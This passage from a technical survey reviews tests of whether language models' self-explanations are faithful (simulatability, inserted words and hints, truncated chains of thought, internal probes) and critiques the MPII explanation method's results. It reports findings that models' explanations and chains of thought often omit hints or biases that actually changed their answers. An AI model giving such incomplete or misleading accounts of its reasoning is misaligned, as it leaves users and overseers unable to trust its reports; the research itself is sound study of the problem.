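| One model for both tasks, explaining its own label | 4.34 | −1.31 |
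| One model for both tasks, explaining without its label | −15.83 | −7.07 |

With explanations from the model in the fourth row, the observer predicted 99.97% of that model's SNLI labels, yet LAS was only 4.34, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The equal weighting probably adds to this uncertainty, because when nearly all explanations leak, the few that don't determine half of the score.

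Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, and LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings.

#### Predicting answers to related questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the leakage problem by asking the observer about a different input. The study turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. One model answered each question and explained its answer. A second model, acting as the observer, then predicted how the first would answer for a record that differed from the original in at most two features. The observer always saw the original answer, so restating it in the explanation gave the observer no new information.

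This version can detect that the model relies on the word "driving". An observer who reads that nobody inside a store is inside a moving car will expect the model to answer "contradiction" again for "Passengers in a car rolling down the street". That sentence doesn't contain "driving", so the model may give a different answer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. Explanations from every model helped, raising the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, they also report the share of its errors that explanations remove:

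NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, going from 80% to 86% gains 6 of the 20 possible points, which is an NSG of 30%. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

These averages include some misleading explanations. For about 6 to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

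An explanation can improve predictions without drawing on knowledge of the model's own reasoning, because any sensible argument for an answer shows the predictor how a sensible model might treat similar cases. To test whether such knowledge contributes, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, with drops of 2.3 to 3.0 points in the other three families. They take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The models' own explanations had a consistent advantage, but the replacements still delivered 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

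### Inserting words and hints into the input

A more direct approach is to cause a change in the answer and check whether the rationale mentions the cause. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert words into an input until the answer changed. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". T5 answered "neutral". When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", it answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person". The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the only word that had changed.

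Atanasova and colleagues combined these insertions with random adjectives and adverbs. When the label changed, the explanation omitted the inserted words in 49 to 58% of cases on e-SNLI and 82 to 88% on CoS-E, depending on how the model produced its explanations. An omission doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because an inserted word can shift a model's attention to a different part of the sentence, which may then be the real reason for the new label. The researchers think this is rare but did not test it.

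Another test builds a new input from the explanation. For example, the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat" becomes the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model had labelled the original pair neutral but labelled this one entailment, so the reason it gave was not enough to produce the same answer. Such failures occurred for 8 to 10% of the e-SNLI test set, although fewer than half of the explanations fitted the templates needed to run the test.

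Passing the insertion test means little on its own, because a model can pass by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the label. One model mentions 18 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80. It passes the original test 90% of the time, but it mentions 90% of insertions whether or not they change the label, so the correlation between mention and effect is zero. A second model mentions 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. It passes only 60% of the time, but the correlation is 0.5, and its explanations are more informative about which insertions changed the label.

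#### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

The inserted-hint test applies the same idea to chains of thought, using an insertion that experimenters expect to affect the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option. If the model switched to that option, a second model checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

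Zaman and Srivastava used three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and three kinds of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When the hint was hidden in metadata or given as a visual mark beside the option, nearly all of them omitted it. They describe this as consistent with earlier work, including Chen and colleagues' (2025) work on reasoning models.

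They dispute what it means, however. A chain of thought has to compress a large computation into a few sentences, so it can be incomplete without being false. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- When they drew several chains for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, it was close to 90% with 16 chains. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and extra chains made little difference for the metadata and visual hints.
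- Some chains that omitted the hint still affected the answer. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.
- Part of the hint's effect passed through the text of the chain, even when the text did not name the hint.

*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could cause plainly illogical reasoning, or could act as a slight bias that builds up almost unnoticed from sentence to sentence.

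Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the chain irrelevant. But their evidence is mostly about causal faithfulness, while the hint test concerns explanatory faithfulness. A hint can influence the answer through the chain without the reader being able to tell. Users normally see only one chain, so it helps them little if another of the 16 would have mentioned the hint.

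Mayne and colleagues also object that the test works only when hints can sway the model. As models improve and resist such hints, fewer cases remain to examine, and a model could look better even if its explanations haven't changed.

### Cutting short or corrupting the chain of thought

The tests so far change the input. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the rationale instead. They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason about multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer based on what remained. If the model gives the same answer with most of the reasoning removed, the removed part probably made no difference.

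They summarize the results as the area over the curve (AOC). *CASE* (2026) writes it as 1 minus the area under the curve that shows how often the shortened chain gives the same answer as the full one. Take some chains of four sentences, with these invented results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the full chain | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips of equal width. Their average heights are 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, so the area under the curve is the mean of these, 0.70, and AOC is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If agreement were 96% with no reasoning and rose by one point per sentence, AOC would be 0.02. A higher AOC means the answer depends on more of the chain.

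In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of everyone owns at least four. The model correctly reached 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model clearly used the altered text, since it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

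| Task | AOC, cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model relied on its chain of thought much more on some tasks than on others, and this reliance poorly predicted whether the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

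A high AOC shows that the reasoning influences the answer, but not that it does so in the way a reader would assume. The wording could carry a hidden code, like the hyphen in the beer reviews, or the model might benefit only from the extra computation it does while writing. Lanham and colleagues tested both possibilities. Accuracy stayed about the same when they reworded the reasoning, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so neither possibility seems to explain the gains. AOC also can't detect a hint that shaped the reasoning from the start, because the answer would still depend on the reasoning.

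Reasoning with a low AOC may still be true. A model may answer an easy science question immediately and still describe correctly why the answer is right and how it got there. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful, though there are more ways for it not to be.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measures how often the shortened chain leads to the correct answer, whereas Lanham and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own final answer.

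### Why the tests disagree about model size

Developers would like to know whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Four studies give three different answers.

| Study | What it measures | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How often reasoning changes the answer | One family, up to 175 billion parameters | Falls from 13 to 175 billion on seven of eight tasks |
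| Siegel and colleagues | Whether explanations mention the inserted words that mattered | 75 models, 0.5 to 72 billion | Rises |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether explanations help predict answers to similar questions | 18 models, open and proprietary | Rises in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, no clear trend in proprietary models |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether a model can edit an input to change its own label | Ten models, 1 to over 70 billion | Rises by 12 points per doubling |

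The last row is from Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked each model to label a film review or an NLI pair, edit the text as little as possible to change its own label, and then label the edited version. They define faithfulness as the share of edits that change the model's label. The 12-point figure comes from a regression that controls for the dataset, the model family and the prompt.

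The decline that Lanham and colleagues found is the easiest to explain, because they measured reliance on the written reasoning, and a more capable model can answer more questions without it. On simple addition problems, reasoning also changed the answers less often as models got larger or the problems got easier. The other three studies measured explanatory faithfulness, so a large model could describe its decisions better than a small one while depending less on what it writes.

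The studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Kalyvas and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both found that larger models did better within open model families. That trend has to flatten at some point, because going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, and gaining 12 points with each would add more than 70 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering above a modest level of capability. Most of the proprietary models they tested are probably above that level.

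The two tests also require different skills. Replacing "dull" with "wonderful" throughout a film review will change the label given by almost any competent model, whether or not "dull" caused the original label. The "driving" model could also pass. If asked to remove the contradiction from the store and car pair, it might write "People are walking through a shop". The label would change because "driving" was gone, but the edit wouldn't show that the model had identified the word as the cause. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from better writing and better classification. It is harder to predict answers to new questions well using only these skills.

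Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they asked models to identify the key reasons for a label before editing, the edits got smaller and overlapped more with words that people had marked, but changed the label less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible and less faithful by this measure.

Each test measures a different property, so a model's ranking can depend on the choice of test. Sun also concludes that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks and applications.

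### An objection to the tests themselves

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. They take the three assumptions listed by Jacovi and Goldberg and argue that each one fails:

- The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so identical reasoning doesn't guarantee identical predictions.
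- A missing comma or a change in spacing can alter the answer, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar for the model.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from memory, so deleting words needn't change its answer. Altered text can also trigger refusals or contain patterns that help the model pass.

All three problems are real, but researchers can measure the first. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the best score any predictor could reach given the randomness in those answers. The limit on NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

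The second problem weakens the insertion tests less than Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, because those tests look for small changes that alter the answer and don't assume that similar inputs get similar answers. If inserting a comma changes a diagnosis, an explanation that lists only symptoms has left something out. It may be unreasonable to expect a model to identify such influences on its answers, but a user would still want to find out about them.

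The third objection is strongest against deletion scores and artificial text. It also applies to corrupted chains of thought, since a model rarely has to continue from a mistake that someone else planted. Mayne and colleagues avoid most of it by using real records and letting two features change together. Even a deletion test can be informative when a model answers from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves observe that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and removing them doesn't change the answer, the explanation was wrong.

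Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Self-explanations have a small advantage over explanations by other models, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether training can make models better at describing their internal representations and mechanisms. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability as a separate criterion because, according to a footnote, it is rooted in plausibility and faithfulness. They therefore leave out the approach that best withstands their objections.

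They propose instead to judge explanations by whether people can act on them. Faithfulness would still need testing, because they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That requirement seems too strict when readers can check the argument themselves, as with the LSAT answers, but someone auditing a loan decision for bias does need to know what the model relied on.

### Comparing a stated reason with the internal mechanism

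All these tests observe a model from outside. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked at internal computation in a case where the cause of the answer was known. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the full study attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

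The explanations therefore left out a major cause. While writing them, the model may not have used its information about the expert, and may have invented a justification for the answer it saw in the conversation. Or it may have used that information without mentioning it, which would produce the same text.

To distinguish them, Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of internal evidence: a few components that account for most of the effect, internal values that influence the explanation when copied from the answering stage, and a pattern of activity that encodes which option the expert named. All three searches produced promising numbers, but each needed a control to show that the result depended specifically on the expert's choice.

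The control mattered most in the strongest case. In one model, a pattern in the internal activity predicted which option the expert had named with an R² of 0.95. Altering the activity along this pattern shifted the model's next-word probabilities during the explanation more than altering it along a random pattern of matched geometry did. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled labels, and the resulting pattern, which no longer encoded the named option, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the explanation drew on the expert's opinion.

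None of the three methods gave sufficient evidence in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activity by different amounts, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the link is "not established", because the information could have travelled by a route that these interventions did not affect. Like external tests, internal measurements can give a false positive when the control is too weak. The explanations almost never mentioned a sentence that had changed the answers to about two thirds of the questions, and this behavioural finding does not depend on the internal measurements.

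## Updating the answer and the explanation together at every word

Most systems that explain their answers either choose the answer first, and so can't revise it while writing the explanation, or write the explanation before they have an answer to explain. In 2022, Liu and colleagues presented MPII, which keeps a provisional answer and revises it at every word of the explanation. The name refers to the mutual promotion of inference and interpretation, their terms for answering and explaining.

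The MPII paper criticizes earlier methods on two grounds. Heatmaps, alignments and word lists are hard for people to read, and the methods that do write sentences let only one of the two tasks, predicting and explaining, help the other. Its examples are NILE and the explanation-first model of Camburu and colleagues, which both use explanations to choose a label. The second criticism is too broad, because in Camburu and colleagues' label-first model, e-INFERSENT, the answer already guides the explanation. MPII adds influence in both directions while a single explanation is being written.

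Liu and colleagues call the method "multi-level" because it changes both the model's architecture, through the Stepwise Integration Mechanism, and its training objective, through Adversarial Fidelity Regularization (AFiRe).

### From the first guess to the final label

MPII uses a Transformer, the standard neural network for text, with an encoder and a decoder. While the decoder generates the explanation, it also maintains a label vector ℓ that represents the current answer.

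1. A small network produces the first guess, ℓ₀, from the encoder's vector for a marker at the start of the input.
2. Before writing word t, the decoder mixes the label vector with wₜ₋₁, the vector of the last word it wrote. A gate aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions: mixₜ = aₜ · ℓₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ) · wₜ₋₁.
3. From this mixture, the earlier mixtures and the encoded input, the decoder computes a vector vₜ and uses it to pick the next word.
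4. A second gate, bₜ, controls how much the same vector changes the answer: ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ · C(vₜ), where C is another small network.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the explanation ends. The label with the highest score in the last label vector is the final answer.

Both gates are themselves small networks. The first reads the label vector and the last word, and the second reads the label vector and vₜ, so the proportions can change at every word. (In step 2, a further network converts the label vector to the size of a word vector.)

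Step 4 adds to the old label vector instead of replacing it, so the first guess stands unless later steps outweigh it. For example, invented scores of 1, 1 and −1 for contradiction, neutral and entailment correspond to probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. If C(vₜ) is (2, −1, 0) and bₜ is 0.5, the scores become 2, 0.5 and −1, and the probability of contradiction rises to 79%.

Liu and colleagues plot a change of this kind for the premise "a couple standing on what looks like a peer or boardwalk" and the hypothesis "a couple hugging each other at the park". The correct label in the dataset is contradiction. The model's first guess made entailment unlikely but didn't separate the other two labels. It then wrote "a park typically does not have a peer or boardwalk", and contradiction pulled away from neutral at the words "does" and "not". (The word "typically" is really an argument for neutral, since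 an unusual park could have a boardwalk.)

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of faithfulness because the prediction is so sensitive to the explanation. But the model computes the word and the label update from the same vector, vₜ, so the two can shift together even if the written word has no effect on the answer. The decoder also reads the encoded input again at every step, which alone might have moved the label towards contradiction. A test could separate these possibilities by replacing "does not" with other words partway through and checking whether the final label changes, much as Lanham and colleagues did with chains of thought. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

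The design doesn't provide the pipeline's guarantee either, because MPII's label depends on the input at every step.

### Recovering the input from the explanation

AFiRe adds a second model, the backward network, which takes a label and an explanation and estimates the probability of the original input. An explanation that fits thousands of sentence pairs doesn't identify the one it was generated for, so rewarding recovery of the input should discourage vague explanations.

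The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the input, L the label and E the explanation. The derivation has four steps:

1. By definition, I(X; L, E) = H(X) − H(X | L, E). The first term is the uncertainty about the input, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the label and explanation are known.
2. The remaining uncertainty is the average of −log P(X | L, E), so I(X; L, E) = H(X) + average of log P(X | L, E).
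3. Nobody knows the true distribution P(X | L, E), so the backward network's estimate Q(X | L, E) replaces it. The average of log Q can't be higher than the average of log P. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.
4. Therefore I(X; L, E) ≥ H(X) + average of log Q(X | L, E). Since H(X) depends only on the data, training can raise the bound only through the second term.

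For example, suppose four contradictory sentence pairs are equally likely, so that H(X) is 2 bits. If the model explains all four with "A person cannot do two things at once", the explanation doesn't help to identify the pair, and the mutual information is 0. If the model gives a different explanation for each pair, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the backward network gives the right pair a probability of ½, the lower bound is 2 + log₂ ½ = 1 bit, which is valid but 1 bit below the actual mutual information.

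#### What the adversarial terms add

The simplest approach is to train both networks to raise this bound. *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the method, explains that the backward network then learns only from text that the first network generated. If that text is uninformative, the backward network still learns to link it to the right inputs, and its rewards become unreliable. The two networks could in principle end up using a private code, like the hyphen in the beer reviews.

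Their remedy is to make the networks compete. Liu and colleagues adapt it to labels and explanations. With every term written as a log-probability, the objective is

log P(L, E | X) + log Q(X | L′, E′) − log Q(X | L, E)

where L and E come from people and L′ and E′ from the model. The model adjusts its weights to raise this quantity, and the backward network adjusts its own to lower it.

- The first term is ordinary training on human labels and explanations.
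- The model raises the second term by writing explanations from which the backward network can recover the input. The backward network lowers it by refusing to recover inputs from generated text.
- The third term trains the backward network to recover inputs from human explanations.

The backward network also treats generated explanations paired with the correct label as negative examples, so the model can most easily earn a reward by writing explanations that resemble human ones. The reward is used to train the model through the same kind of sampling method that Lei and colleagues used for their selector.

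Pan and colleagues warn that such training is unstable. To stabilize it, they limit the size of the backward network's weights and reduce the penalty when generated text is already close to the human text. The objective Liu and colleagues give for MPII doesn't include this reduction.

In dialogue experiments, Pan and colleagues found that competition helped. The similarity of a Transformer's replies to human replies rose from 0.828 to 0.835 with the simple objective and to 0.859 with the adversarial one. Liu and colleagues didn't train MPII with the simple objective, so their results don't show whether MPII needs the adversarial terms.

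Pan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the adversarial part of AFiRe amounts to reducing the distance between the distributions of generated and real text. The real text here is the human explanations in e-SNLI. Moving closer to them makes the generated explanations more plausible, but it does not train the model to describe its own computation. The proof therefore does not support Liu and colleagues' claim that AFiRe "ensures faithfulness".

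### Where the accuracy gain comes from

The table shows the main results on SNLI. BLEU measures how many word sequences an explanation shares with human-written ones (higher is better). Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and lower values are supposed to indicate fluency. Repetition measures how much explanations for different inputs resemble each other.

| | Accuracy | BLEU | Repetition | Perplexity |
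|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | – | 22.51 | 0.40 | 30 |
| e-INFERSENT | 83.96 | 22.40 | 0.72 | 24 |
| Transformer | 80.12 | 23.63 | 0.69 | 68 |
| Transformer + MPII, no AFiRe | 86.47 | 27.93 | 0.64 | 41 |
| Transformer + MPII | 87.32 | 28.64 | 0.52 | 37 |
| BART + MPII, no AFiRe | 89.79 | 31.01 | 0.59 | 29 |
| BART + MPII | 91.85 | 31.26 | 0.51 | 27 |

The headline result is a gain of 11.73 points, from 80.12% for a Transformer without pretraining to 91.85% for MPII with BART, a large model pretrained on a great deal of text. MPII adds 7.20 points when the same Transformer is used with and without it, and switching to BART adds the other 4.53.

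Liu and colleagues also removed interpretation from the stepwise mechanism. Accuracy was still 85.43%, 5.31 points above the baseline, so letting the explanation help the answer accounts for only 1.89 of the 7.20 points that MPII gains. When they removed inference instead, BLEU fell from 28.64 to 28.31. Letting the answer help the explanation, which they criticized earlier work for neglecting, therefore adds 0.33 of the 5.01 BLEU points gained. Both directions help, but most of the improvement on these two measures comes from something else.

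#### A weak baseline

A poor baseline may be part of the answer. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists a label-only network from 2016 that reached 86.3% with just 380,000 parameters. By 2018, the best single model without a pretrained language model had reached 88.9%. The 80.12% baseline is close to what simple networks achieved in 2015 and 2016, and even the Transformer with MPII scores below the best label-only models of 2018.

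Generating explanations probably didn't cause the low baseline. In Liu's 2023 follow-up paper, a similar Transformer scored 80.62% without explanations and 79.46% with them.

#### No label-only BART

Testing whether explaining helps BART requires a BART model trained on the same data without explanations. Liu and colleagues don't report one, but others have published results for similar models.

*E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) trained BART-large, which Liu and colleagues' code also uses, to explain and classify in a much simpler way. The decoder writes the whole explanation, then runs once more over the finished text, and a small classifier predicts the label from the last position. The method uses no gates, provisional answers or backward network. The model card for *bart-large-bn-adapter-3.17M-snli-model3*, a label-only BART-large on the public model-sharing site Hugging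 Face, gives another point of comparison.

| | SNLI accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BART + MPII, no AFiRe | 89.79 | 31.01 |
| E-BART | 90.1 | 32.70 |
| Label-only BART-large | 91.71 | – |
| BART + MPII | 91.85 | 31.26 |

The full system's accuracy is only 0.14 percentage points higher than the label-only model's, a difference of about 14 of the 9,824 test pairs. The comparison is rough, because the model card refers to an "evaluation set" that may not be the test set. It suggests that MPII lets BART generate explanations with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that generating them makes BART noticeably more accurate.

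The stepwise mechanism on its own is no better than E-BART on either measure, so it seems to help BART far less than it helped the untrained Transformer. With BART, AFiRe adds 2.06 points and may be the more useful half of the system.

#### Commonsense questions

On CommonsenseQA, BART with MPII scored 60.21%, against 58.15% for CAGE. Again, the two systems differ in pretrained model as well as method, since CAGE answers with BERT. *UnifiedQA* (2020) reports a more suitable baseline, a BART-large that scored 62.5% after training on the answers alone. The MPII and BART-large scores may come from different subsets of the questions, but they provide no evidence that MPII raises accuracy on this task and are consistent with a loss of about two points.

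Without AFiRe, BART with MPII scored only 52.83%, well below CAGE. Liu and colleagues conclude that AFiRe uses explanations to improve inference. But the stepwise mechanism may have made BART considerably worse here, and AFiRe may have recovered most of the loss. That would fit the results of Wiegreffe and colleagues, whose models lost little accuracy on e-SNLI when they also generated explanations, but much more on CoS-E.

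#### Other NLI datasets

Liu and colleagues also tested the SNLI-trained Transformer on two datasets it had not trained on. The last row shows the label-only network that Camburu and colleagues used as their baseline.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80.12 | 55.92 | 53.21 |
| Transformer + MPII, no AFiRe | 86.47 | 56.42 | 53.84 |
| Transformer + MPII | 87.32 | 58.73 | 56.54 |
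| Label-only InferSent | 84.01 | 57.00 | 53.27 |

The stepwise mechanism adds 6.35 points on SNLI but only about half a point on each of the other datasets, so most of its benefit seems specific to SNLI. AFiRe helps less on SNLI, where it adds 0.85 points, than on MultiNLI (2.31) and SICK-E (2.70).

Liu and colleagues attribute MPII's gains on new datasets to more reliable explanations that suit the new domain, but they don't report the quality of those explanations, which may be poor. When Camburu and colleagues checked e-INFERSENT's explanations for correctly labelled examples, 30.64% were correct on SICK-E and only 1.92% on MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic. MPII's explanations may be better, but confirming that would require reading them.

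Liu and colleagues report each result as a single number, without the spread across training runs. For e-INFERSENT, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.26 points on SNLI and 1.43 on SICK-E. A 3.33-point gain on SICK-E is probably real, but results can vary more with adversarial training than with ordinary training, so the smaller differences between versions of MPII are uncertain.

### Better explanations or fuller restatements

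MPII's BLEU scores exceed the human score of 22.51, which is a reason to distrust BLEU. Camburu and colleagues calculated the human score by comparing a third person's explanation of each test pair with the other two. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task because a model whose explanations were mostly wrong scored almost the same as the human explanations. The comparison with MPII also leaves out their best explainer, the explanation-first model that can look back at individual input words. Its BLEU score was 27.58, only about one point below the Transformer with MPII.

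Perplexity has a similar problem. On commonsense questions it worsened from 129 for CAGE to 196 for BART with MPII, but the human explanations scored 454, presumably because CoS-E contains so many fragments and odd sentences. A measure on which people do worst isn't much use for judging fluency, so this increase and the drop from 68 to 37 on SNLI are both weak evidence about how fluent MPII's explanations are.

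A more serious concern is that AFiRe rewards explanations from which the input can be recovered, and the surest way to make an input recoverable is to repeat it. "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" allows perfect recovery but explains nothing, which is why Camburu and colleagues had workers rewrite explanations of this kind. Kumar and Talukdar went further when training NILE and dropped every example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. The third term of AFiRe's objective protects only partly against repetition. It should lower the reward for restatements that look unlike human text, but human explanations also reuse many input words.

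Some of MPII's published explanations are restatements. One premise describes a statue in a museum that nobody seems to be looking at, and the hypothesis adds that the statue is offensive and people are angry that it is on display. The human explanation is that "not all statues are ignored because they are offensive". MPII's explanation, that such a statue "does not imply the statue is offensive or people are mad", follows the template closely. For a question about what people aim to do at work, MPII generated the answer "complete job" and the explanation "what people aim to do at work is to complete job".

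It is less clear that AFiRe is responsible. The version with AFiRe copies more from the input in two of the four published comparisons and less in the other two. One case where it copies more describes a family feeling ocean waves at their feet. The version without AFiRe inferred that they were "at the beach", so they could not also be at a restaurant, while the version with AFiRe repeated "feeling ocean waves" and lost this useful inference. The other is the work question, where the version without AFiRe wrote only "people want to complete job". E-BART, which has no backward network, also writes "Just because a young family enjoys feeling ocean waves..." for a different hypothesis about the same family, so the training data alone can evidently produce this copying.

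Measuring how much of the input appears in the explanations, with and without AFiRe, would show whether AFiRe increases copying. The published scores can't show this. Copying the input could raise BLEU, because the human explanations also reuse words from the input, and it could lower repetition, because different inputs produce different copies.

### Whether the label and the explanation fit each other

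Liu and colleagues measure what they call fidelity in two ways. One is the Critic-Score, which comes from a classifier trained to decide whether an explanation belongs with a given input and label. Its positive training examples are human explanations from e-SNLI. The negative examples keep the input and label but use the explanation from another input with the same premise or hypothesis. The classifier was 97% accurate on its own test set.

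Four annotators also rated the explanations for 300 test examples from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. They rated how well the explanations fit correct and incorrect predictions, how well the correct label could be chosen from the explanation alone, and how fluent the explanations were.

| | Critic-Score | Fit, right answers | Fit, wrong answers | Label from explanation | Fluency |
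|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-INFERSENT | 82.41 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.34 | 4.23 |
| Transformer | 82.27 | 3.30 | 3.21 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
| Transformer + MPII, no AFiRe | 92.09 | 4.01 | 4.12 | 4.33 | 4.36 |
| Transformer + MPII | 95.93 | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.51 |

MPII improves on the baseline in every column. These results are better evidence than BLEU scores that its explanations suit its answers, and the agreement between the classifier and the annotators strengthens that evidence.

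A high Critic-Score is still easier to get than it sounds. SNLI's annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so an explanation taken from another pair with the same premise usually argues for a different label. The phrasing often reveals which one, as Kumar and Talukdar pointed out. The critic could detect many of the negative examples by checking whether the phrasing fits the label, and many others by checking whether the explanation uses words from the right hypothesis. An explanation that only restates the input in the label's typical phrasing would pass both checks.

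Part of the 13.66-point rise may also come from better answers. The critic was trained only on correct labels, so it may reject some explanations because the label is wrong, and MPII predicts fewer wrong labels than the baseline.

Above all, the critic has no access to the model, so two models that produce the same label and explanation get the same score, even if one used the stated reason and the other used a shortcut. The invented "driving" model could score 100 if a separate writer justified its answers. The Critic-Score measures consistency, which is a form of plausibility and weaker than faithfulness.

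Brand and colleagues used a similar test and interpreted the results more cautiously. They trained a judge to use a claim and an explanation to predict whether the claim was true, then checked whether its verdict matched the original model's. The verdicts matched for 86.8% of claims when one model gave both the verdict and the explanation, and for 85.8% when two separate models did. Brand and colleagues describe this as some evidence, but not conclusive proof, that joint models are more consistent.

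Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the human annotators agreed in their ratings. The ratings for wrong answers must be based on few examples, since a model with 87.32% accuracy would make about 38 errors in 300 examples and the baseline would make about 60, not necessarily on the same examples.

If the ratings are right, MPII's explanations fit its wrong answers slightly better than its right ones (4.38 against 4.17). Liu and colleagues count this as a strength, and it might help a developer find the source of an error, but a well-fitting argument for a wrong label could mislead someone deciding whether to trust the answer. Nobody in the study used the explanations to make a decision.

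Brand and colleagues tested how E-BART's explanations affect people's judgements of factual claims. People wrongly accepted false claims in 122 of 260 judgements without explanations and in 93 of 260 with them. But with explanations they also wrongly rejected true claims more often, in 47 of 260 judgements instead of 34. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 70% to about 73%, and much of the effect was that people became more sceptical of every claim.

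### What came after MPII

No one seems to have published an independent replication of MPII. Liu and colleagues released their code, but the MPII results listed with it are copied from the paper. The closest successor is *Parallel Sentence-Level Explanation Generation for Real-World Low-Resource Scenarios* (Liu, Chen and Dai, 2023), which has the same first author. It cites MPII but abandons its central idea.

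Their reason is speed. A model that updates its answer at every word can't give a final answer until it has written the whole explanation. Their system, C-NAT, generates all the words at once:

1. An encoder reads the input, and a small network predicts how many times to copy each input word into the decoder.
2. The decoder turns these copies into the words of the explanation, choosing each one without seeing the others.
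3. A classifier reads the label from the same decoder vectors at the same time.

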